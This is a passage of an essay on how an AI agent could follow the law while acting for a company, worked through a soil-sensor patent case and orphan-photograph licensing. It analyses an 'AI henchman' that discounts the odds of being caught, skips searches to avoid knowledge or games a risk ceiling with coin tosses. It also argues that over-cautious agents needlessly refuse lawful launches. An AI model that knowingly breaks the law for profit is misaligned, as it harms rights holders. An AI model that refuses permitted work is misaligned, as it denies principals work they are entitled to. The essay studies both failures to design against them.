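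O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an AI system could count as knowing whatever someone gives it while it is working, and perhaps also facts that appear often in its training data. The first rule works well for a search agent. The second would cause trouble if courts also attributed that knowledge to the principal, because every customer of a model trained on patents would then count as knowing the patents that appeared most often in its training data.

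*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says that principals typically try to escape liability by arguing that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its authority. Neither argument would protect the sensor company from ordinary damages, because the company itself sells the sensor. Similarly, Bloomberg Government's *Invisible AI Patent Risks Your Legal Team Is Probably Missing* (2026) says that a company that carries out every step of a patented method infringes the patent, even if an AI system suggested the method.

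### What an agent's logs prove

Human engineers rarely leave a record of every patent they glance at, but agents often do. The law firm Steptoe's *The Agents That Hacked Hugging Face Left Notes for Each Other* explains that the federal rules on exchanging evidence cover data "stored in any medium", so a patent owner could demand an agent's notes like any other document. The notes could help show whether infringement was wilful and whether someone induced it.

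A log can show that the agent opened a patent on a certain date, but not that anyone at the company read it. It may also contain the agent's chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this text to a person's written explanation of what they were doing and why, but warn that the chain of thought may not reflect how the model reached its decision. They are especially wary of treating the absence of guilty "thoughts" as a sign of innocence. In *Agentic AI as Evidence*, the consultancy Secretariat expects courts to need experts to explain such records, and mentions a proposed federal rule on the reliability of machine-generated evidence.

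*Halo* made logs more useful to honest companies. Under *Seagate*, a company could rely on a defence its lawyers worked out years later. Now it needs evidence of what it believed at the time, such as a dated comparison showing why the agent thought the sensor lacked an element of the patent claim. A log that read "claim probably covers our sensor; owner unlikely to sue" would be damaging.

### Whether an AI agent can have a guilty mind

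*Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an AI system can carry out a forbidden act but cannot have the guilty mind that most crimes require, and that its decision-making obscures the intent of the people behind it. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the scholars Gervais and Nay take the opposing view that the difficulty disappears if intent means a pattern of behaviour. Courts already infer intent from conduct, and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds.

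O'Keefe and colleagues also favour a practical approach, in which courts could assess an agent's mental state from its instructions, reasoning and behaviour, and perhaps one day from scientific measurements of its internal workings. They add that for many rules, a developer can ignore mental state altogether. For example, an agent that never makes false statements to obtain property complies with a law against knowingly making them, whatever it "knows".

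This shortcut fails for inducement. The company does nothing wrong by teaching farmers a watering method unless it knows that the method infringes. Without the knowledge requirement, an agent would have to avoid giving instructions for any method that might infringe a patent it didn't know about, which is a stricter rule than any human seller faces. Another of O'Keefe and colleagues' suggestions suits this case better, which is to consider what a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected to happen.

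### Good and bad reasons for not searching

There are reasonable arguments for letting an agent skip a patent search. No US statute requires one, and Congress deliberately left companies free to decide whether to consult a lawyer. Searches also turn up many vague or invalid patents. Breyer worried that the threat of triple damages would push companies to settle or to give up lawful activities, and an overly cautious agent with a list of 300 doubtful patents could have the same effect.

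However, the owner suffers the same infringement whether or not the company knew. Lemley's workaround also developed when searching was expensive. It would spread widely if developers built it into agents that work for millions of companies.

Justice Kennedy, dissenting in *Global-Tech*, thought that wilful blindness is not knowledge, and that how blameworthy it is may depend on a person's reasons for remaining blind. A law-following agent can skip a search because it would cost too much for what it is likely to find, but not to avoid what it might find. O'Keefe and colleagues expect such an agent to determine whether an action runs an undue risk of breaking the law, and it cannot do this honestly while avoiding evidence about the risk. To tell the two reasons apart, the agent can ask whether it would still skip the search if knowing about a patent carried no extra penalty. The henchman in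 the example above skips even a free search purely because of the penalty.

### Rules that reward searching

Some legal rules protect people who looked into the law and made a reasonable mistake. A US court must waive statutory damages if a non-profit library, archive or school reasonably believed that its copying was fair use, an exception to copyright. According to the legislative notes in the U.S. Code (2007), the copyright owner should have to prove that the institution lacked good faith. The sensor company doesn't get this protection, since it sells its booklet for profit. In a credit-reporting case discussed in *Halo*, the Supreme Court found that a company had not been reckless, because its reading of the statute had a basis in the text and no appeals court or regulator had warned against it. An agent that checks the statute and the guidance before acting puts its principal in a similar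 position.

Other rules protect people who are ignorant, whether or not they searched. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Unicolors, Inc. v. H&M Hennes & Mauritz, L. P.* (2022), a mistake in a copyright registration does not invalidate it if the applicant did not know the relevant law. This protects artists who fill in their own forms, but gives them no reason to read the law first. An independent-invention defence in patent law, which Mulligan and Lee discuss, could even discourage companies from reading patents, because a company that had read a patent would find it harder to show that it invented the method itself.

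Lawmakers could reverse the incentive by increasing the penalty for avoidable ignorance. Suppose courts doubled the damages whenever a reasonable search would have found the patent. In the example above, the expected cost of not searching would rise from $6,000 to $10,800, so the henchman's cheapest choice would be to search and redesign, at $8,400. Courts would then have to decide what a reasonable search would have found, which is easy to overestimate after reading the patent. Small companies without good search tools would also pay more, so the rule would be fairer once cheap, reliable AI search is widely available.

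## Deciding whether to proceed, redesign, ask or refuse

The patent search on the soil-moisture sensor found nothing, but by the earlier estimate there is a 7.9% chance that it missed a blocking patent. The agent must now decide whether to launch the sensor, search further, change the design, sell a small batch first, ask somebody, or refuse. Licensing isn't an option yet, because a company can only license a patent or a class of works that somebody has identified, and the agent doesn't know whether there is anything to license.

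### The chance of breaking the law and the chance of being caught

Suppose the launch would earn the company $10,000, an infringement would cost the patent's owner $200,000, and owners successfully sue over one infringement in ten. An AI henchman multiplies the 7.9% chance of infringement by the one-in-ten chance of a successful suit and by $200,000. The expected cost is about $1,580, so launching looks worth about $8,400 and the henchman proceeds. A law-following agent uses the same facts but leaves out the chance of a suit. Its expected harm is $15,800, which makes launching worth about −$5,800, so it decides against the launch.

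US tax law already has a similar test that excludes the odds of being caught. A taxpayer who has paid too little can avoid one penalty if the position on the return had "substantial authority", meaning strong enough legal support. *Substantial understatement of income tax*, a regulation in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), states that the chance that the return won't be audited "is not relevant" to that test. *Tax return positions*, a guide for accountants in The Tax Adviser, points out that low audit rates cannot justify a position even in part.

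The harm must be treated the same way as the probability, so the $200,000 must be the owner's loss, whether or not the owner is ever compensated.

### Predicting what a court would decide

An agent can also break the law by misjudging a rule it did find. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent that trusts its own reading might sometimes reach a radically unorthodox conclusion, and that agents ready to act on such conclusions could threaten the stability of the legal order. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide, since courts have the authority to settle disputed questions.

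Suppose the agent estimates a 10% chance that a court would treat the temperature sensor in the handle as equivalent to the one in the invented patent. If that risk is independent of the 7.9% risk from missed patents, the chance of infringing at least one patent is about 17% (1 − 0.921 × 0.9).

The prediction has to assume an honest trial. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, the agent should not count on bribing or intimidating judges or jurors, lying under oath, illegally hiding evidence or persuading the president to grant a pardon. These might change the verdict, but they would not make the act legal. Federal judges face a similar restriction when they predict how a state's highest court would rule on state law. They may study that court's past decisions, but they may not reason that the judge with the deciding vote takes bribes. In the sensor case, the agent should imagine a court that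 has read all its logs. It should also assume that the owner sues, because otherwise the odds of being caught would again affect the prediction.

O'Keefe and colleagues point to rules that bind the executive branch but are unlikely ever to reach a judge. An agent working for a government department would need a way to interpret these rules other than predicting how a court would rule. They also worry that a single district judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once, and suggest that panels of judges drawn at random from around the country hear such cases first.

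Predicting what juries will forgive can also become circular. If a million agents skip a soil test because they expect juries to forgive it, skipping the test becomes common practice, which juries tend to forgive.

### Five options for the sensor

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the patents the agent found clearly do not cover the sensor, so the 7.9% is the whole risk. Five of its options then compare like this:

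| Option | Calculation (dollars) | Expected value | Chance of infringing at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 10,000 − 15,800 | −$5,800 | 7.9% |
| Search further for $2,500 and stop if a patent turns up | 9,408 − 3,947 − 2,500 | +$2,960 | 2.1% |
| Redesign for $3,000 | 10,000 − 3,000 − 2,000 | +$5,000 | 1% |
| Sell a small batch | 2,000 − 1,580 | +$420 | 7.9% |
| Refuse | 0 | $0 | 0% |

The further search raises recall from 80% to 95%. Out of 760 launches in which the first search found nothing, 60 have a blocking patent. The further search finds 45 of these, and the company cancels those launches. It goes ahead with the other 715 and earns $10,000 on each, but 15 of them infringe, and in each of those a patent owner loses $200,000.

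The redesign replaces the salt correction, which is assumed to carry most of the risk, with a method from expired patents. It is a software change, so it costs far less than the $30,000 redesign in the earlier example. A 1% risk remains because somebody may have patented a new combination of old methods.

Selling a small batch cuts the profit by four fifths but the harm by nine tenths, because a company that has put little money into a design can drop it cheaply if an owner of the infringed right comes forward. It does not make infringement less likely.

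These values depend on rough estimates. Launching now breaks even at a 5% risk (10,000 ÷ 200,000), and the earlier range around the 7.9% estimate was 4% to 14%. Launching would be worth +$2,000 at 4% and −$18,000 at 14%. The redesign has more room for error, because it pays as long as the remaining risk is below 3.5%. The further search would beat the redesign only if it cost less than about $460. At ten cents a patent, that would pay for reading 4,600 patents, which might be enough for a narrow technical field.

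### A ceiling on the probability of breach

Expected value cannot be the whole rule for a law-following agent. If the launch would earn $300,000 instead of $10,000, it would be worth +$100,000 even if the agent were certain that a patent covered the sensor. A ceiling removes such options before the agent compares their value. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of agents that offer help without being told to, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) have the agent first discard every action that lacks authorisation or exceeds a limit on severe risk, and then weigh the benefits of staying silent, asking, assisting and acting.

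If the chance of infringing must not exceed 2%, the agent has to rule out the immediate launch and the small batch, which each carry a 7.9% chance, and the further search, which ends in a launch with a 2.1% chance. That leaves the redesign and refusal, and the redesign is worth more.

The further search fails by a tenth of a percentage point if the agent measures the risk at launch, but passes if it measures before the search. Before the search, the chance that this plan will end in an infringement is 15 in 760, or 1.97%, which is under the ceiling. At launch it is 15 in 715, or 2.10%, because the cases in which the company stopped no longer count. The later measurement is safer because an agent can manipulate the earlier one. For example, it could toss two coins and launch the unsearched sensor only if both came up heads. This would cut the chance of infringing, measured before the toss,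 to a quarter of 7.9%, or 1.97%, without making a launched sensor any less likely to infringe.

Measuring late can also leave an agent with no permitted action. Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017), in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, studied agents that promise at the start to reach a goal with at least a certain probability. In one of their examples, an agent can keep a promise of 80% overall, but bad luck on the first step may leave it where no plan succeeds 80% of the time. If it had to meet the 80% limit again at that point, it would have no permitted action. The sensor company can always refuse before the launch. But once it has sold 500 sensors with a promise of support, continuing may infringe a patent and stopping may breach a contract. So before each such step, the agent should check that it will still have a lawful option afterwards.

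The same paper requires the promise to hold in every world the agent might be in, whereas a Bayesian would average over those worlds. For the sensor, the paper's requirement would mean comparing the ceiling with the top of the range, 14%, instead of the central value, 7.9%.

### Whether the ceiling should vary

A flat ceiling on the probability of a breach doesn't account for how bad the breach would be. A 2% ceiling forbids the small batch, whose expected harm is $1,580, but allows the redesigned launch, whose expected harm is $2,000. A 2% risk of registering a few days late with a German agency is trivial, but the same risk of a battery fire in an aircraft's hold is intolerable. Permanent harm, such as a pilot's death, should also count for more than harm the company can pay for later, such as patent infringement.

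Tax practice has graded thresholds of this kind, although they determine penalties and not whether the tax is due. Each percentage below is the chance that the taxpayer is right. The lower figures, from the Federal Bar Association's *Reliance on Authorities Penalties and Penalty Defenses* (2022), are working approximations.

| Standard | Chance of being right | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | At least 20% | Positions that the return discloses |
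| Realistic possibility | About one in three | Accountants' professional default |
| Substantial authority | No official figure, but less than "more likely than not" | Most undisclosed positions |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Tax shelters, even if disclosed |

An accountant can thus prepare a return with a position that is 80% likely to be wrong, as long as the return discloses it. The tax office then knows where to look, and if the position fails, the taxpayer pays the tax. The rules for tax shelters are stricter. A legal system can therefore relax a standard for harms that are visible and easy to repair. This doesn't justify accepting a 20% chance of being right for the sensor, because a patent owner who has never heard of the company receives no such disclosure.

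Graded ceilings are also easier to abuse. The agent would have to judge how serious each possible breach is, often under pressure from a principal who wants to launch. A principal could split one large launch into ten small ones so that each qualified for a lenient ceiling. A ceiling that looks strict for a single action may also be far too loose when applied to a million such actions.

A developer can reduce these problems by setting the categories in advance, letting the agent move an action only to a stricter category, and counting all batches of one product as a single launch. With those safeguards, a separate ceiling for each category seems better than a single ceiling, which would have to be low enough for battery fires and would then forbid much ordinary business.

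### Why damages are not a price

The case for treating law as a price is strongest when damages cover the whole loss. If the company earns $300,000 from the launch and pays the owner $200,000 in damages, the owner has lost nothing and the company is $100,000 better off. A ceiling that forbids the launch seems to waste that gain.

But the owner has to find out, sue and win before receiving anything, and in the example only one in ten does. A patent also gives its owner the right to refuse permission or to ask for a share of the $300,000, and an agent that decides on its own to infringe and pay takes that right away. Money also can't adequately compensate for some harms.

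O'Keefe and colleagues connect this dispute to two older views of legal duty. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who looks at the law only to predict what will happen to him, which is how an AI henchman behaves. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart described people who accept a rule and use it to guide and judge conduct, whether or not they think it morally right. A law-following agent can behave like these people even if nothing in it counts as accepting the rule.

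Existing law does not let companies pay to escape their duties either. Directors breach their own duty of good faith if they intentionally make a company break the law, and courts can dissolve companies that repeatedly break the law. A human agent has no duty to obey an unlawful instruction, and remains personally liable if they obey one.

Any ceiling above zero on the risk of breaking the law still accepts some breaches. A law-following agent may run a small risk of a breach it has tried to avoid, but it may not knowingly choose a breach because the profit covers the damages. This restriction is a problem when laws are bad or outdated, since O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop. A person who thinks a rule is invalid can break it openly and defend the act in court. An agent could help prepare that case without breaking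 the rule on its own initiative.

### Too much caution and too little

Ceilings work badly for laws that require "reasonable" conduct, because nobody knows exactly what a court will consider reasonable. Calfee and Craswell showed in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) that this uncertainty can make companies either too careless or too careful. They also wrote about the problem in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

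In their model, x is the amount of risk a company takes, B(x) its benefit, L(x) the harm that others can expect, and F(x) the probability that a court will find that much risk unlawful. If an unlawful risk makes the company liable for all the harm, its expected gain is

B(x) − F(x)L(x)

The company might escape liability, which tempts it to take more risk. But each extra precaution also lowers the chance that it will have to pay for any of the harm, which tempts it to take less. At x*, the level of risk that is best for everyone together, the balance of the two temptations is

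[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*)

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which L and F rise with x. If the result is positive, the company will be too careless, and if it is negative, too careful.

Suppose the sensor company has to decide how many kinds of soil to test before it tells farmers to water by the readings. Testing more kinds costs more and prevents more crop losses. Two sets of guesses about the courts lead it to opposite mistakes:

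| Kinds of soil tested | Cost of tests | Expected crop losses | Total cost to everyone | Company's cost if its chance of liability is 95%, 80% or 10% | Company's cost if its chance is 40%, 30% or 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $38,500 | **$22,000** |
| 20 | $20,000 | $15,000 | **$35,000** | $32,000 | $24,500 |
| 30 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | **$31,000** | $32,000 |

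Testing 20 kinds is best overall. If the chance of liability drops steeply between 20 and 30, the company tests 30 to be safe. If the chance is low and changes little, it tests only 10.

Calfee and Craswell also found that the incentives to take too much and too little care need not cancel out, even if courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. Dislike of risk makes overcaution worse. If courts charge a careless company only for the extra harm its carelessness caused, only the temptation to be careless remains. Their model describes profit-maximising companies, but an agent that minimises its principal's liability would make the same mistakes.

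A 2% ceiling on the chance of liability would not correct them. Under the first set of guesses, the chance is still 10% after testing 30 kinds of soil, so the agent would have to keep testing or refuse to sell. For standards like this one, it makes more sense for the agent to aim for the level of care a court is trying to identify. It would test 20 kinds, record why it stopped there, and accept that a court might disagree.

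Getting a clearer rule may help more than fine-tuning precautions. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, point out that a company at its best level of caution gains very little from adjusting it slightly, but greater uncertainty directly raises the chance that a regulator will disapprove. They think this helps explain why large companies lobby for clear rules, and will even accept less favourable rules if they are clearer.

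### When a question is worth its cost

A question is worth asking only if some answer to it would change what the agent does. Suppose an expert could say for certain whether a blocking patent exists. The company would launch and earn $10,000 if there were none, or redesign and earn $5,000 if there were one. With that answer, it would earn about $9,600 on average, compared with $5,000 if it redesigned without asking, so the answer is worth at most $4,600. A legal opinion costs tens of thousands of dollars, so it isn't worth buying here, and it couldn't be certain because lawyers can't read the secret applications.

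An agent is often unsure about several things when its principal has little patience for questions. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, worked out which questions to ask then. In their main example, a user tells a robot to turn off a switch across a room. The fastest route dirties a carpet, and others involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot knows that it may change some things, such as its own position, and that it must not change others. If it doesn't know whether it may change something, it treats the change as forbidden until the user allows it.

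The robot first works out which uncertainties matter. It never asks about a box that no good route would touch. If it may ask only a few questions, it compares the possible sets of questions. For each set, it calculates how much worse its result could be, given the least favorable answers, than if it had asked a different set. It picks the set for which this worst-case regret is smallest.

Suppose the founder will answer only two questions, and the agent wants to know three things:

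1. whether the founder's former employer has any claim to the salt correction
2. whether a contract lets the company combine that correction with a weather service's forecasts
3. whether a university allows commercial use of its own correction software

The founder's correction with forecasts would add $10,000 to the value of a basic sensor, but it needs good answers to questions 1 and 2. The same correction without forecasts would add $7,000 and needs a good answer only to question 1. The university's software would add $9,000 and needs a good answer only to question 3.

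| Questions asked | Answers that cause the most regret | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | No to the founder's correction, yes to the university's | $9,000 |
| 1 and 3 | Yes to the founder's correction and the forecasts, no to the university's | $3,000 |
| 2 and 3 | Yes to the founder's correction and the forecasts, no to the university's | $10,000 |

"Yes" means that the company may use the item. The agent should ask about items 1 and 3, although the most valuable plan depends on items 1 and 2.

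Zhang and colleagues proved that their algorithm finds the set of questions with the smallest worst-case regret. In 1,500 simulated rooms, each with ten carpets, it had the largest advantage over a simpler method when there were many relevant doubts and the robot could ask about a moderate number of them. When the robot could ask about only one or two, the simpler method usually did nearly as well. Shortcuts in choosing the questions make them less useful but do not make the robot less safe, because it still changes nothing without permission. A later paper by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, deals with a robot that has no safe plan at first. The robot asks as few questions as it can to find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

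These guarantees assume that the robot has a complete model of its surroundings, that the user answers correctly, and, in the main version, that permission for one thing gives the robot no information about permission for another. The first assumption is the hardest to meet in law. The method suits doubts that an agent can name. The robot knows that the carpet is there, so it can ask whether the user minds it getting dirty. A secret patent application isn't on the agent's list of doubts, because the agent doesn't know that it exists. If the agent treated every feature of the sensor as forbidden until somebody confirmed that no patent covered it, it could never launch, because nobody can confirm that.

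### An agent that defers to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a theoretical agent designed to handle dangers that nobody has named. The agent learns from numerical rewards and has a mentor, such as a person, who can choose an action for it. It assigns a probability to each of many models of how the world might work. At each step, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a set level, such as 95%. It then looks for the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

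The agent also estimates how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor choose if that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter proved that, in the long run, this agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. They also proved that if an event has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. This holds even if the designers could not describe the event, so they would not need a list of forbidden acts.

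The third proof relies on an imagined world that matches the real one until the event occurs, after which all rewards are zero forever. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps this world among its models. It therefore gives any plan that causes the event a worst-case value of zero, and either chooses something else or asks the mentor. If β is the share of probability that the agent covers, w the probability it first gave to the true model, and c the first probability of the imagined world divided by w, the chance that it ever causes the event on its own is at most

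(1 − β) / (cw)

With w = 0.1 and c = 0.01, keeping that chance below 2% requires β to be at least 99.998%.

The guarantee requires the true world to be in the agent's collection of models, and computing the agent's choices is feasible only for very simple collections. The results about performance and asking describe what happens eventually, and they give no bound on how many questions the agent asks before then.

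The larger difficulty for a law-following agent is that most new acts are lawful. Launching this sensor is unprecedented whether or not it infringes a patent, so a very pessimistic agent would leave the launch to its mentor, who cannot see the secret patent applications either. Precedents can also be unlawful. If the mentor has already printed photographs without permission, the theorem no longer gives any assurance that the agent won't do the same. Deferring to a mentor therefore suits grave and unfamiliar acts, where a careful person would probably notice that something was wrong, but it does little to reduce the patent risk.

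### The cost of refusing

Refusal can cause a net loss even though the table gives it a value of zero. Suppose 100 companies have redesigned sensors that each carry a 1% risk of infringement. If all their agents refuse, they prevent about one infringement, which saves the rights holder $200,000, but they also stop 99 lawful launches. The companies give up $700,000 in profit after redesign costs, for a net loss of $500,000.

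That calculation leaves out the benefit to farmers. If the original sensor would also save them $5,000 worth of water, the break-even risk for an immediate launch rises from 5% to 7.5%. Launching at a risk of 7.9% would still be wrong, though by a small margin.

Needless refusals are also harder to notice than breaches. A patent owner may sue over an infringing sensor, but nobody is likely to sue when an agent's needless refusal keeps a lawful one off the market. A developer who counts only breaches will therefore tend to make agents too cautious, and frustrated principals may switch to an agent that follows instructions without checking whether they are legal.

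An agent can often refuse one part of a task and finish the rest. By the earlier estimate, an unmarked farm photograph still has a 76% chance of being under copyright after a search that finds no owner. That is above any sensible ceiling for printing it without a licence or a legal exception. The agent can still go ahead with the sensor, replace the photograph with a new one or one whose copyright has clearly expired, and tell the founder what it left out and why.

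### Whom to ask

The principal is the best source for facts in its own files and for how much of its own money it will risk. Tax preparers may rely in good faith on what clients tell them, but according to The Tax Adviser they must make reasonable inquiries if the information looks wrong or incomplete. The same rule would suit an agent working for a founder who says an old employment contract is "nothing to worry about". But the founder cannot give away other people's rights. Tang and colleagues propose that an agent keep a record of what it has permission to do, for what purpose and until when, and change that record only after verified consent. The founder's approval of a draft booklet would not count as permission from the photographer's family.

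A lawyer can help when the agent has found a rule but is unsure how to interpret it, for example whether a temperature sensor in the handle is equivalent to one in the tip. The agent should ask for the lawyer's reasons as well as the conclusion. Under the tax regulation in the eCFR, a professional's opinion is not itself legal authority, but the statutes and cases behind it may be.

A regulator's answer can carry more weight. Under the same regulation, a written ruling issued to a taxpayer counts as substantial authority for that taxpayer's position, unless the request misstated or omitted an important fact or later law supersedes the ruling. An agent that asks a regulator about the radio or the battery therefore has to include the unfavourable facts. Regulators answer only for their own rules, so they cannot rule out a private patent on the sensor.

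Only the right-holder, or someone acting for them, can give permission to use a particular patent or photograph. Writing to a patent's owner may reveal the company's plans and prompt a demand for money, so it makes sense only after the agent has found a patent that the sensor probably infringes and cannot cheaply design around it. The agent can write to the photographer's daughter about the six stamped photographs and leave them out unless she agrees, but it has nobody to write to about the other thirty-four.

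## Getting a licence when owners are unknown or numerous

After the agent's appeal in Salina, a family recognises twelve of the unmarked farm photographs as an uncle's work, and the local newspaper finds seven in its own archive. With the six stamped prints, whose copyright passed to the photographer's daughter, that makes 25 photographs with known owners. The agent has found no owner for another ten, and it cannot tell whether copyright in the last five has expired.

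The company needs a licence, meaning permission to copy on agreed terms, for every photograph still under copyright. The agent can ask known owners for one, but this is impractical when there are thousands of them and impossible when an owner can't be found. Some countries have created substitutes for the owner's permission, but few of these cover a commercial booklet on sale in the United States and Germany.

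### Consent and payment

In a 1972 article, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described two ways the law can protect a right. A property rule forbids anyone to take the right without the holder's consent, so the holder can name a price or refuse. A liability rule lets someone take it without consent if they pay an amount that a court or official sets. A property rule protects a homeowner's garden from a neighbour who wants it, but only a liability rule protects it from a government that needs the land for a road.

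Copyright usually works as a property rule, but there are exceptions. In the United States, a band may record its own version of a song already on sale without asking the songwriter, as long as it pays the official rate. Patent law has moved slightly toward such exceptions since the Supreme Court decided *eBay v. MercExchange* in 2006. American courts no longer order infringers to stop almost as a matter of course, and a patent owner that makes no products often gets only money. But a court decides this after a lawsuit, and the chance of such a ruling doesn't give anyone permission to infringe beforehand.

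Calabresi and Melamed thought liability rules made sense where bargaining would cost too much, for instance because a buyer needs the consent of many people. Orphan works are an extreme case, since no bargain can take place. But under such a rule, an official may set the price too low. Some owners would also refuse at any price, such as a family that doesn't want a company to use a picture of their dead grandmother to sell electronics.

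Only lawmakers and courts can replace one rule with the other. Suppose the founder offers to put $50 for each orphan into a separate account and print the pictures anyway. An owner who turned up later might well accept the money, but the company would still have infringed, because it would have invented a liability rule for its own benefit. A law-following agent has to find an existing scheme.

### When the owner is known

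Buying a print does not transfer its copyright, so the founder's receipt from the estate sale doesn't help. The agent writes to the daughter, the uncle's heirs and the newspaper to ask for a licence, and describes the use exactly: 5,000 printed copies, sold with a sensor in the United States and Germany, with a credit beside each picture. If the company also wants a photograph on the box or the website, it has to ask for that too.

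The agent then checks that whoever replies has the right to agree. The daughter may have two brothers who also inherited the copyright. In the United States, one co-owner can usually grant a non-exclusive licence (one that leaves the owners free to license other people) without the others' consent, but has to share the money with them. Under German law, heirs generally have to act together, so the agent should ask all three to sign. A newspaper normally owns the copyright in its staff's photographs but may not own it in a freelancer's. People in the photographs may also have rights in their own image, which a copyright licence doesn't cover.

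Suppose the daughter agrees for $50 a picture and the uncle's heirs ask only for a credit. The newspaper licenses four photographs at $75 each but refuses to license the other three, which it wants for its own book. The agent now has permission for 22 photographs at a total cost of $600. It has to drop the other three because their owner was found and refused.

### What a user of an orphan work must do and pay

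The main schemes for orphan works differ most in when the user pays and how much control owners regain if they come forward. The last row describes a licence for large collections, which may include orphan works.

| Scheme | Who searches | When the user pays | If the owner appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal of 2015 (not law) | User | Only after an owner appears | Owner gets an ordinary fee, and a court may restrict further use |
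| EU exception | Library, museum or similar institution | Only after an owner appears | Owner can end the use and claim fair compensation |
| UK licence | User | Before the use | Owner can claim the fee for eight years |
| Canadian licence | User, with further research by officials | On terms that officials set | Owner can collect until five years after the licence expires |
| Japanese licence of 2026 | User | Before the use | Owner can have the licence cancelled and take the money |
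| Extended collective licence | Nobody before the use | Under a contract with a collecting society | Owner can claim payment and usually opt out |

The American proposal, a limitation on remedies, would reduce what a right-holder can recover from a user who first searched properly for the owner. Under the version Amer and Weston set out for the US Copyright Office, the user would also have to file a notice of use, credit the author where appropriate and negotiate in good faith with an owner who made a claim. The use would still infringe, but the owner could recover only "reasonable compensation", defined as what a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed just before the use began.

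That timing solves the problem in Chiang's example of the house on somebody else's land. If a farm photograph normally costs $50 to license, the company would owe $50 even after printing 5,000 booklets. A court could still order the company to stop, but it would have to consider the harm to a user who had relied on the rule. Non-profit libraries, museums and schools would pay nothing for non-commercial educational, religious or charitable uses if they stopped promptly.

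Photographers and illustrators had campaigned hard against the similar bill that stalled in the House in 2008. Pictures easily lose their credits online, and no good registry of images existed, so an honest searcher could fail to find a photographer who was alive and working. By 2015 many libraries had lost interest in such a bill because courts had found that some large digitisation projects were fair use. That left Congress under much less pressure to act, while the opposition remained. Amer and Weston objected that fair use alone gives users little reason to look for owners.

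The EU exception lets libraries and similar institutions digitise orphan works and put them online without paying in advance, but the sensor company cannot use it. Once an institution in one member state has recorded a work as an orphan, institutions elsewhere in the EU can rely on that record. A later study for the European Commission found that few institutions had used the exception.

### Official licences in Britain and Canada

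Britain's Intellectual Property Office began licensing orphan works in October 2014. The scheme opened up more than 91 million works, according to Wallis's *UK launches orphan works licensing scheme*. The office's *Orphan works licensing scheme* (2020) records 40 applications covering 144 works in the year to August 2020.

The price of a licence can hardly be what keeps non-commercial users away. According to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Orphan works commercial and non-commercial licences* (2016), a non-commercial licence costs ten pence a work plus tax, for up to seven years. One application can cover 30 works, and when the scheme opened the application fee was £20 for one work and £80 for 30. Searching for the owners costs far more than these fees if each work takes as long as the British Library's books did.

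The UK Intellectual Property Office keeps licence fees for eight years in case the owner appears, but owners have rarely benefited. Its *Orphan works licenses in the UK* (2020) reports 20 claims from right-holders in almost six years and no payments. The person who requested the figures counted 1,074 applications on the public register, 101 of them withdrawn. Some of the claims may have been mistaken, but some real owners probably had little reason to pursue the money, because non-commercial licences cost only ten pence.

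The Copyright Board of Canada has kept better figures. Bonin, Péloquin and Demers (2025), in *Understanding the Unlocatable Copyright Owners Licensing Program*, counted 344 applications to the Board from 2012 to 2025. The Board granted 77 licences (22%) and refused 29, while applicants withdrew or abandoned the other 238. It charges no application fee, but licensees pay royalties. In most years it decided complete applications faster than its target of 45 business days.

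These numbers understate the scheme's success. In 47% of the withdrawals, or about 112 applications, somebody had found the owner, while only 77 applications ended in a licence. The Board's staff do their own research and ask applicants for proof of their searches, so the scheme seems to work partly as a second search. *Unlocatable Copyright Owners*, by the Canadian collecting society Access Copyright, describes how the society holds royalties for missing owners after a licence is issued and keeps looking for them.

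The scheme's main legal defect is that it covers only published works, which was the reason for 16 of the 29 refusals. A film-maker who wanted three YouTube clips could not get a licence, because putting something online does not count as publishing it under Canadian copyright law. Prints that a studio made for one farming family would probably not count as published either. So the scheme excludes many of the old photographs for which it is most needed.

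Running such a scheme also takes staff. The blog Excess Copyright (2025) complains that the Board cost C$5.67 million in a year when it issued only eight decisions on missing owners, though that sum also covered setting royalties for much of the country's music and copying. If a developer taught its AI agents to apply whenever a search found no owner, they could file a year's worth of applications (26) in a minute, and people would still have to read them.

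### Japan's licence for owners who do not answer

Canada's Copyright Board distinguishes owners who cannot be reached from those who cannot be found. Bonin and colleagues describe a film-maker who wanted to use recordings of sounds from space. NASA appeared to own them but never confirmed this, and the film-maker withdrew the application. The US Copyright Office similarly refused to treat owners who do not reply as missing.

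Since 1 April 2026, Japan has offered a licence for some uses of a work when its owner does not respond to a user. A user who has found the owner's contact details and written to them can apply after 14 days without a reply (Terazawa 2025, *Introduction of New Licensing System for Orphan Works Under Japanese Copyright Law*). The work must be published and not managed by a collecting society, and the owner must not have published the information that users need to ask for permission. The licence lasts up to three years, and the user can apply to extend it. Japan's older licence, which remains available, has no time limit but requires that the owner be unknown or impossible to contact.

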